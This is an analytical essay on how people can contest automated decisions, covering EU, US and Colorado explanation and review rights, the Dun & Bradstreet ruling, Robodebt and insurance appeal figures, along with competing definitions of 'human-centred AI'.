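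Our applicant with the hospital stay could cite a norm that lenders should not penalise people for payments they missed because of serious illness, while the bank could cite its policy of refusing anyone below 0.50. Software could settle this dispute only if someone wrote both norms in formal logic and specified which is stronger. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the approach sound in principle but difficult to use for this reason. The criticism is fair, though their own account avoids ranking norms only by letting the bank's standard prevail. It also requires information that is hard to obtain, such as the true effect of a hospital stay on repayment.

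Other writers agree that a challenger needs to know what is supposed to make the decision right. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision takes "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency about the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct serves contestability better than seeing the algorithm's inner workings. According to *Let Me Take Over*, showing that a contested decision was "correct and permissible" means looking at its wider context, including whether it was fair. Aler Tubella and colleagues (2020) propose combining rule-based methods with established software engineering so that people can contest black-box decisions. A program could check whether the bank ever counted a payment missed through illness, provided someone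 had recorded the illness and adopted a rule against counting such payments.

None of this determines which norms should count. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* considers cases where people reasonably reject the standards behind an algorithm. Drawing on political philosophy, it argues that an organisation should be able to defend its system on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. This requirement would rule out refusing loans because of applicants' star signs, but it helps much less in choosing between 0.50 and 0.455, because reasonable people could accept either.

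Arguments about the threshold, or about using AI at all, therefore probably belong to contestability in the broad sense, where groups can challenge the system. *Transparency as design publicity* proposes that organisations declare their design choices and their justifications for them, so that the public can debate and revise them. The justifications don't have to persuade everyone at the start. If a campaign got the bank to lower its threshold to 0.455, an applicant refused at 0.46 last year would still need a way to have their case reopened.

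## Explanation and review rights in practice

Applicants have to find out what data the bank held on them and how its system used it before they can contest a refusal. In 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court considered how much a company must tell applicants.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her creditworthiness too low. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK that information. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more than it already had, but lost in 2019.

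The agency still told CK nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information. She had learned that the agency gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She had also received a score suggesting very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK challenged the council's decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its explanation was true.

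The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU court held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, even if the system is complex. The explanation must be concise and clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them.

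The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, one that says how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. They also held that the agency had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the actual assessment.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance with a general rule like this. The ruling helps applicants, but someone who wants to contest a loan decision may first have to argue about secrecy.

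The judges did not adopt the expert's list, so people in CK's position will often have to take an explanation on trust. CK had reason to be suspicious only because her score so obviously conflicted with the refusal.

### A notice for the loan applicant

Suppose the loan officer's involvement was not meaningful, so the refusal counts as solely automated and the judgment applies. Suppose also that the income figure came from an outside supplier of payroll data. If our applicant asked for an explanation, the bank could write:

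> We refused your application because our scoring system estimated a 46% chance that you would repay the loan, and we require at least 50%. The system used your monthly income of €2,100, reported by a payroll data supplier; one missed payment, reported by a credit agency; and your more than five years with the same employer. The income and the missed payment lowered the estimate. If your recorded income had been €2,400 and everything else had been the same, the estimate would have been about 51% and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it without the missed payment. The system does not take into account why you missed a payment. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you want to tell us more about them, you can reply and attach any evidence you have, such as a payslip. A member of staff who can approve the loan will review your case.

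The third paragraph is the kind of counterfactual that the judges thought might be enough to explain the logic. But the second paragraph would help our applicant most, and it rests on an older right, the general right to see one's data, which is separate from the right to an explanation. The judges noted that people can use this older right to check whether their data are correct. A bank that mentioned only the missed payment might have a decent argument that it had explained its system, but the applicant would not know about the wrong income.

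The fourth paragraph probably goes further than the judgment requires. The bank should include it anyway, because an applicant who missed a payment because of a hospital stay can't otherwise know that the system didn't take the stay into account.

This right is also weak in practice because applicants have to invoke it. A bank can send a one-line refusal and explain itself only to those who ask, normally within a month of the request. Sending the full notice with the refusal would cost little more and reach applicants who don't know they can ask.

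### Explanations of decisions that a person took

If a loan officer took a meaningful part in the decision, the GDPR's guarantee of an explanation does not clearly apply, because the law ties it to solely automated decisions. For loans, the consumer credit directive also provides a right to an explanation. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment whenever it involved automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of that processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

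Article 86 of the AI Act creates a broader right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for credit scoring or recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant, for example, would ask the bank rather than the company that supplied the software.

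People probably can't rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, when the Act's high-risk rules for these uses start. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will matter less for loans than for jobs. If a recruiter read a candidate's application properly before rejecting it, the candidate could use Article 86 to learn that the system had ranked them 61st, that the recruiter had read only the top 70 applications, and that the recruiter had rejected theirs for lack of a licence. An explanation of the model alone would leave out the recruiter's part in the decision. But Article 86 doesn't oblige the employer to correct anything or decide again.

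### Adverse-action notices in US lending

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current wave of AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

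The reasons can still contain very little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Similarly, our applicant might read "income" and wrongly conclude that €2,600 a month was not enough.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct some wrong data. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. This would help our applicant if the €2,100 came from an error in the agency's records, but not if someone at the bank mistyped it. Neither statute gives the applicant a general right to have a person reconsider the loan, even after an agency corrects its records.

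### Colorado's law and its rules

Colorado has added such a right. Its law on automated decision-making technology takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it in May, has a stricter definition of meaningful human review than most. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output".

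The law applies when a system's output materially influences a decision. The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November that include a test for this, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If a system produces a score or recommendation about someone and the organisation looks at it before or while deciding, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the organisation decided against the output also counts.

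Under the GDPR, a bank can argue that the rules on automated decisions don't apply because a loan officer is involved. In Colorado, the decision is covered by the law because the officer saw the 0.46 score, unless the bank can show that the officer did real work on the decision. This is still a little odd for applicants, because a bank that can prove its officers are conscientious may not have to offer the new rights.

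The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, details how officials meant the rights to work. An organisation must explain an adverse decision within 30 days, giving the principal reasons and disclosing any score behind them. If it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision, it breaks the rules. A lender that already sends a federal notice needn't repeat the reasons, but must add information about the system and the applicant's rights.

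The draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment Kerry Thornhill filed on a later draft, argues that naming a category of data doesn't tell people what to investigate. A job applicant who reads only "employment information" can't do much, but one who learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve can dispute the count or the requirement. The criticism is right about the first letter, though the August draft partly addresses it by letting people request all the specific data the system used about them.

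The draft's rules on correction would help our applicant. If the bank didn't get a figure from the applicant and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word is enough to establish that it is wrong. Otherwise the bank may ask for a payslip. Once the error is established, the bank must repeat the decision process with the correct income and send the applicant the result. The right covers only facts. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that people can't demand the correction of scores, predictions or opinions, so the applicant could directly challenge the €2,100 but not the 0.46.

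The draft asks for a human reviewer who didn't make the original decision and bars automated decision systems from assisting. Two of its examples suggest different reviews for the applicant with the hospital stay. In one, a landlord's system refuses to renew a lease because of rule violations, but it has no record that investigations cleared the tenant. Running the system again would be useless, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop's system refuses a credit card because the customer's credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and needn't look at anything else.

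The hospital stay is more like the first example, since the bank's system also lacked an important fact. But the bank would surely cite the second example. The applicant's best chance is to explain the hospital stay in the request, because the draft tells reviewers to choose the type of review in light of what the person has told them.

Organisations must provide this review only where it is commercially reasonable. Under the draft, the organisation has to prove that a review would not be commercially reasonable, and a review is presumed to be reasonable when someone faces severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as housing. That presumption would rarely apply to an ordinary consumer loan.

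Some of these details have since changed. For example, the August draft gave organisations ten business days to answer a written request for information about the system, while Staney reports a 15-day limit in the adopted version. Staney also reports that the rules are not yet final and that a court order prevents enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the National Law Review, that order dates from April, when the challenge concerned an earlier Colorado law.

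Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for at least a year between publication of the final rules and the start of any duties. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw reasonably objects that this promise neither binds the office nor defines such violations, which should worry consumers too.

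The four sets of rights compare as follows:

| | GDPR, for solely automated decisions | AI Act, Article 86 | US federal lending law | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That the organisation uses automated decisions | None in Article 86 itself | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Reasons | On request: how the system used the person's data | On request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Specific principal reasons, or how to get them | The system's role; principal reasons in the August draft |
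| Correction of data | Yes | No | Errors in credit reports | Wrong facts, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | Yes, if the decision rests on contract or consent | No | No general right | Where commercially reasonable, within 45 days |
| Remedy | Complaint, court action, compensation | Complaint to the authority that supervises AI systems | Applicants can sue for breaches of the credit law | Enforcement by the attorney general only, after 60 days to fix the breach |

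Colorado and the EU also differ in how much of the contestation process they specify in advance. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) uses a distinction by the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban between a contestation rule, which fixes details such as deadlines and formal requirements, and a contestation standard, which only establishes a right to contest. Article 22 of the GDPR is close to a pure standard. Colorado mostly uses contestation rules, so an applicant who has heard nothing by day 46 knows that the bank is late. However, the new law doesn't let that applicant sue over the delay, whereas EU law does.

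### When the person has to disprove the figure

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which checked benefit recipients' reported income against tax records, shows how much the burden of proof matters. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for much longer periods, often a year. Unless the recipient supplied better information, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

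Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The student correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

To clear this up, the student had to produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. If they couldn't find any or never saw the letter, the government could use the average to calculate a debt. Recipients had to disprove the average, even though it didn't show what they had earned in any particular fortnight.

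In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not establish a debt this way. When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Everyone who received a claim could in principle have objected, but most paid at least part of it instead.

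*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation using an AI system should have to show that its decision was fair and met the relevant norms. A bank can't apply this literally to income, or it would have to lend to anyone who claimed to earn enough. Asking our applicant for a recent payslip is reasonable because they can easily get one. The Australian demand was unreasonable because the records were old, the government had no good evidence of its own, and anyone who failed to produce the records ended up in debt.

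Colorado's August draft handles the difference fairly well. It lets an organisation ask for documents, but the person wins if neither side has any and the figure came from somewhere else. It also suspends an adverse decision during the review where possible. Suspension would have helped people facing debt collectors far more than it helps our applicant, who still has no loan while the refusal is suspended.

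### Appeals in US health insurance

Few lenders publish how many refusals people appeal, but US health insurers have to report such figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older and disabled people. In 2023, according to the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, or 6.4% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. An insurer generally has up to 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment the patient has not yet had, or 72 hours if the case is urgent.

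These figures don't separate refusals that involved an algorithm from those that didn't, so they provide little information about AI. They also don't show that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help.

Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal, and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reached the right result, the share of all refusals that were wrong would lie between

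a × r and a × r + (1 − a).

If 11.7% of refusals are appealed (a = 0.117) and 81.7% of those appeals succeed (r = 0.817), the share of all refusals that were wrong is between 9.6% and 97.9%. The lower figure assumes that every unappealed refusal was right, and the upper figure assumes that they were all wrong. If one in ten unappealed refusals was wrong, the overall share would be about 18%.

Even the lower figure isn't fully reliable. An appeal often succeeds because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable given what it had. This makes little difference to the patient, but anyone judging the system needs to know whether it misread the file or the file was incomplete. In our applicant's case, the file was incomplete.

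A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how easily people confuse the reversal rate on appeal with the error rate among all denials. The plaintiffs alleged in 2023 that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to cut short patients' care. They based that figure on their claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those numbers, the error rate among all denials could be anything from about 0.2% to almost 100%. UnitedHealth denied using the tool to decide on coverage.

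A low appeal rate doesn't show that an insurer's refusals are correct. Robodebt showed that hundreds of thousands of people may pay debts they don't owe. A bank or insurer that wants to know its error rate should have someone re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

### Whether the explanations help

Most of the 14 AI regulation experts whom Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* thought people need an explanation before they can contest a decision. The experts came from European universities and public institutions. Each sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, then advised both a fictional benefit claimant whom an algorithm had flagged for possible fraud and the agency that used the algorithm. The researchers based theiction on a system used by France's family benefits agency, which covers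 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for investigation.

Based on the interviews, Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explainability, which covers how the system works, from normative explainability, which covers the reasons and rules behind a decision and who is responsible for it. The sentence about €2,400 in the bank's notice is descriptive. The notice contains almost no normative explanation, since it doesn't explain why the bank requires a 50% chance of repayment or why a missed payment should count after an illness.

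The experts also pointed out that people can contest decisions outside court, for instance through an ombudsperson, either alone or as a group. Several doubted that the claimant could achieve much alone. One thought "she doesn't stand a chance", because the system used indicators that were biased against people like her and that she could hardly change. Another warned that an agency offering good explanations and appeals would be "submerged by requests". These are opinions about an imagined claimant, so they aren't evidence of how often real challenges fail. But the point about biased indicators fits a weakness in all the rights above, which help people show that the organisation misapplied its policy but do much less for those who object to the policy itself.

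Research from 2026 is more critical of the explanations themselves. SmarterArticles describes a review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber which found that academic attempts to connect the law with explainable AI mostly fail. It also cites the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski, who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Freiesleben and colleagues add to these doubts by proving that a strange explanation doesn't establish that a decision was wrong. The worry is that a company can satisfy the law by running a standard explanation method and sending out the result, while the person who receives it learns nothing they can use.

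An explanation doesn't have to prove anything as long as it directs the applicant to something they can check, such as "recorded income: €2,100". The judges in CK's case also tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest, so a letter that doesn't help an applicant contest a refusal arguably breaks the law.

This reply is convincing when the file contains a mistake the applicant can recognise. It is weaker for the applicant with the hospital stay. That applicant's file is accurate, so they need reasons for the bank's policy and a reviewer willing to depart from it. The reply also depends on someone enforcing the legal standard. A court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, and more than five years later she was still in court trying to get the explanation.

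## Competing definitions of human-centred AI

Organisations often promise human authority, explanation and contestability by calling their systems "human-centred". The term covers approaches to AI design that put people's needs, control or rights first. These approaches differ in what that involves and in which people come first. A bank's loan model, for example, could be centred on the officer who uses it or on the applicant it scores.

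Two invented benefits systems illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a fraud tool flags suspicious claims and a caseworker decides whether to stop the payments. Caseworkers helped design the tool. They see clear reasons for each flag, have time to check those reasons and can easily override the tool, so they have effective authority. But claimants get a letter that mentions only "irregularities", and nobody will tell them why their claims were flagged, so they have little chance of contesting the decision.

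The second, an appeals system, stops payments without human involvement. It tells each claimant which facts and rule it relied on. Anyone who objects gets an answer within two days from an official who can restore the payments and pay any that were missed.

### A design process built around users

The oldest definition comes from the design of ordinary software and machines. The international standard ISO 9241-210 describes human-centred design as a way to make interactive systems usable and useful "by focusing on the users, their needs and requirements". Designers study the users and the setting they work in, specify what the users need, produce a design and test it with them. If the test reveals a problem, they return to an earlier step.

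For the fraud tool, this might mean watching caseworkers handle real claims and discovering that they need to know how old the wage data is. In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and Sujan (2026) apply the same idea to explanations, treating human-centred explainable AI as a design process rather than a kind of explanation. They collected 330 principles from 35 papers, and following them all would be a lot of work for a designer.

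The fraud tool passes this test as people usually apply it, because its designers worked with its users. But according to a note in the standard, it uses "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" because it also addresses effects on people who aren't users, though in practice the two terms are often treated as synonyms. Designers who followed the broader meaning would also have talked to claimants. The appeals system could pass too, if its designers had tested the letters and the appeal form on the people who receive them.

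### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defines human-centred AI by what people can do with the finished system. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls debating Pattie Maes of MIT in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know a user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and control.

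*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues against a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Each step up the scale reduces human control, so designers seem to have to choose between automation and human control.

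Shneiderman's alternative is a diagram in which automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. A mousetrap is at the bottom left, with little of either. Piano playing is at the top left, because people want to do it themselves. Airbags are at the bottom right, because nobody has time to intervene in a crash. The top right, where both are high, is often the goal, especially for complex tasks that designers don't fully understand.

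A pump that gives hospital patients pain relief could occupy any of the four corners:

- **Low automation, low control:** a drip delivers a fixed dose of morphine.
- **High automation, low control:** a machine varies the dose using body sensors, although these can't measure how much pain the patient feels.
- **Low automation, high control:** the patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes.
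- **High automation, high control:** the patient squeezes the trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose and explains any limit, while a control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

The last design is a good argument that automation needn't reduce people's control. How much control the patient has is less clear, because the patient decides when to ask for a dose but the software decides how much to give. Someone who counts choosing the dose as control would rate this pump lower on that axis than Shneiderman does. Shneiderman acknowledges that both axes still need objective measures. Until researchers develop them, a company's claim that its own product is high on both will be hard to refute.

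He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that depended on a single sensor, and the manual didn't mention the system, so pilots weren't trained to override it. People with too much control make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent, such as engaging reverse thrust before the plane has landed.

Patients who squeeze the trigger control their own pain relief. In most of Shneiderman's other examples, including cameras, thermostats and dishwashers, the user is also the person most affected. In a benefits office, the user is the caseworker and the person affected is the claimant, but the diagram has only one axis for human control. The fraud tool belongs in the top right corner if that axis measures the caseworker's control, and at the bottom if it measures the claimant's. Shneiderman writes mainly about users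 and operators, so the tool probably meets his definition.

The appeals system probably fails. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the whole bottom right quadrant of the diagram as a problem, citing trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before anyone can react. Shneiderman is more permissive, accepting full automation for actions that must be fast and for predictable tasks like changing gear. But stopping someone's benefits isn't urgent like deploying an airbag, and claimants' circumstances vary too much to be predictable. The quick appeals would count somewhat in the system's favour, because Shneiderman wants designers to consider how easily people can reverse a mistake.

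### AI that augments people

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which opened in 2019 under Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, began with broader aims. Its founders wanted AI to draw on more of the depth of human intelligence, to be developed with guidance from research on its social effects, and to enhance people instead of replacing them. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), the institute also emphasises fair impacts and widely shared benefits.

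Augmentation resembles Shneiderman's idea, which also holds that AI should empower people and not replace them. But one of the successes in his 2020 paper is the modern lift, whose automation replaced a human operator. Passengers gained control over their journey while operators lost their jobs, so whether the lift augmented or replaced people depends on which people one considers. Conversely, shift-scheduling software may leave warehouse workers with less control over their day without replacing any of them.

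Discussions of augmentation usually concern workers. The fraud tool easily counts as augmentation in this sense because it helps caseworkers do their job. The appeals system does not, because it takes over caseworkers' original decisions and leaves fewer officials to hear objections. The Stanford institute's aim of widely shared benefits could reverse both judgements, since claimants get very little from the fraud tool, but that aim is too general to determine how much they should get.

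### Human-centric AI as protection

In law and policy, "human-centric" mostly means that AI should respect people's rights and serve their welfare. The purposes of the EU's AI Act, set out in Article 1, include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The preamble describes AI as a tool for people, with "the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". The Act doesn't define "human-centric", so readers have to infer its meaning from the Act's specific duties.

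The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for respect for human rights and democratic values, and for people adversely affected by an AI system to get information that enables them to challenge its output.

In this definition, the human is anyone the system might harm, whether or not they use it. The fraud tool fails, however well caseworkers are treated, because claimants can't get the information they need to challenge a decision. The appeals system can pass if staff monitor it as the AI Act requires, the agency has a legal basis under the GDPR for automated decisions, and the agency can show that the system doesn't discriminate.

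Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues, in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, criticise how policy documents and national AI strategies use the term. They argue that policymakers borrowed the idea from design without working out how it should change when applied to government. A company can ask its customers what they need and watch them use the product. A benefits agency serves claimants, taxpayers and ministers who want different things, and claimants can't switch to another provider.

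### A say for the people affected

Participatory approaches focus on who made the choices about a system. They grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1970s in which trade unions helped shape the computer systems their members would have to use. In a benefits agency, claimants would help decide which data a system may use, what counts as suspicious and whether the agency should have the system at all.

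Organisations most often leave out the last of these choices. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) examines the language of three visions of human-centred AI and argues that they present empowerment as a benefit given from above to people whose participation is already assumed. An agency would fit this description if it bought the software first and then invited claimants to choose the wording of a letter.

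Neither benefits system passes as described, because only caseworkers helped with the fraud tool and nobody consulted claimants about the appeals system. Either could pass if claimants had taken part, although they would be unlikely to agree to the unexplained letters. But it is hard to decide who should take part, because benefit fraud also affects taxpayers and honest claimants who resent it. A panel of ten volunteers can't represent all of them, and an agency could choose ten who were likely to agree with it.

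### What reviews of the term have found

Because the term has so many meanings, researchers have started to review its definitions. Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped the peer-reviewed research that uses the term or its variants and found considerable ambiguity about what it means to design or evaluate human-centred AI. They identified ethical AI and interaction with AI as emerging areas, and proposed a new definition. *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023) also found varied emphases, along with some shared understanding, and proposed another definition, which covers the people affected as well as those involved.

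Later reviews look more closely at what researchers do under the label. *Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) reviews 101 articles, selected from 419, that discuss how people and AI share particular decisions. Of these, 66 study one AI system supporting one person, 13 study teams of people and AI, and 9 study one system serving many people. Explainability is a guiding principle in 45 papers, trust in 29 and transparency in 24, compared with 14 for control and 9 for agency.

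Comes suspects that researchers prefer principles they can measure, and then use the measurements as substitutes for something deeper, such as explainability scores for accountability. The counts are consistent with this but can't show why researchers chose their topics. They also don't describe the whole field, because Comes searched for papers on decision support, values or principles, and was the only person to code them. Her list of 20 principles includes solidarity, usability and sustainability but not contestability, an omission that is relevant to the fraud tool's claimants.

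*From explainable to interactive AI* reviews research on how people interact with AI. It finds that most of this research focuses on explaining how systems work and some on letting users contest decisions, but studies often overlook ways for people to adapt a system or help design its inner workings.

Researchers have also questioned how much the principles affect practice. Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, thought it unclear whether existing principles shift attention from technology to people. Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025) found that few of the applications they reviewed followed the principles.

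### From one user to a group

Comes proposes to replace the single user with a group of people who interpret an unclear situation together, act, see what happens and revise their view, a process the psychologist Karl Weick called sensemaking. The group's goals may change along the way, whereas an optimising system needs somebody to fix its goal beforehand.

Comes is mainly concerned with overlapping crises, where time is short and people disagree about what the problem is. She wants automation that leaves room for different interpretations, control that a network of people can exercise, and AI that supports discussion of values. People should also be able to notice when a system has drifted from its purpose and intervene.

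The fraud tool shows why this might be useful. It might keep flagging people with irregular shifts because their pay varies from month to month. A caseworker who sees two such claims a week may override both without noticing a pattern. If 40 caseworkers compared their cases, they could see that the tool was treating irregular work as a sign of dishonesty, and they might start to question what the agency means by "suspicious". The appeals system has the same weakness if each official settles one appeal and closes the file. Both systems would need a way to pool what people learn.

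The idea has a longer history in research on cooperative work. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021), in *The need to move away from agential-AI*, argue that AI should support a group of competent decision-makers instead of acting as one person's adviser. But in one of their experiments, they showed clinicians heart recordings with two wrong diagnoses, one supposedly from an AI system and the other from a senior cardiologist. The clinicians accepted one of the two 70% of the time, favouring the cardiologist's over the AI's by 57% to 43%. If a respected colleague can mislead people more easily than a machine can, group discussion may spread mistakes as well as correct them.

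Moving to groups also doesn't guarantee that claimants are included. Cabitza and colleagues expect the members of their group to share cooperative goals, which fits a team of caseworkers much better than a caseworker and someone accused of fraud. Comes wants democratic deliberation among a wider group, but offers a research agenda rather than a tested design. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) gives a reason to want the wider group. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, it argues that writing on human-centred AI tends to imagine a universal individual and neglects political life, in which people who differ have to settle things together.

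### Which systems pass

None of these definitions was written with the two benefits systems in mind, so some of the verdicts are open to argument:

| Definition | Who counts as the human | Fraud tool | Appeals system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design process (ISO 9241-210) | Users, and on a stricter reading others affected | Yes in common practice; no on the stricter reading | Yes, if designers tested it with claimants |
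| High automation and high control (Shneiderman) | The user or operator | Yes | Probably not |
| Augmentation | Mainly the worker | Yes | No |
| Protection of rights and welfare | Anyone affected | No | Yes, with monitoring and a legal basis |
| Participation | Those affected | No | No, unless claimants had a say |
| Group sensemaking | Everyone who interprets the situation | Not unless people pool what they learn | Not unless people pool what they learn |

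The pattern follows the second column fairly closely. The fraud tool does better under definitions centred on the person using the system, and the appeals system does better under the one centred on rights. An agency could cite a respectable source for calling either system human-centred.

A system could also satisfy nearly all of the definitions. If the agency kept the caseworkers, gave claimants the reasons and the two-day appeals, and involved both groups in the design, most of the disagreement would disappear. It would come back as soon as money ran short and the agency had to choose between more time for caseworkers and faster appeals.

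### Whether the label excludes anything

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that AI is necessarily human-centred because it always involves a relationship between people and technology. If so, the label rules nothing out. The table suggests a slightly weaker conclusion. Each definition excludes something, but a company that uses the label without choosing a definition can always find one that its product meets.

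*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the related phrase "human in the loop". The term, modelled on "greenwashing", describes language that presents a system in the best possible light by mentioning a human without disclosing what that person can do.

They trace the problem to the metaphor of a person "in the loop". A remotely controlled machine has a loop because its sensors send information to an operator, who sends commands back. A decision about someone's benefits normally produces no such feedback. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A supplier can therefore use the phrase for a person who receives information and let the customer assume that person is in control.

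Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved. They advise anyone who meets such a claim to find out whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. A person with no evident effect on decisions is probably included only for appearances.

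This is good advice, although a careful reviewer of a reliable system may have no evident effect either. The paper is also an argument, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common humanwashing is.

The fraud tool isn't a case of humanwashing, because its caseworkers have time, information and power, and they change decisions. If the agency advertised "a human-centred system in which trained staff decide every case", the description would be true, but a claimant would still be wrong to expect an explanation. Wilson and colleagues touch on this when they remark that people rarely describe decision subjects as being in the loop. Exposing fake reviewers doesn't help someone whose case had a real reviewer but whose letter doesn't explain the decision.

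One advantage of the broad term is that it gives people who work on different parts of the problem a reason to talk to each other. *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a proposal for a meeting of academic and industry researchers, observes that research communities use different words for similar topics but share the aims of benefiting humanity, respecting human rights and reducing harm. Someone who designs screens for caseworkers may never read a paper on appeals, but might hear one presented at a conference on human-centred AI. Capel and Brereton likewise want more collaboration between researchers who build AI and those who study how people use computers.

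A vague term can also help governments reach agreement. Countries that would argue for years about when a person must review a decision can agree much sooner that AI should be human-centric, and work out the duties afterwards. The EU did roughly this in the AI Act, which uses "human-centric" in Article 1 and sets out the requirements in later articles.

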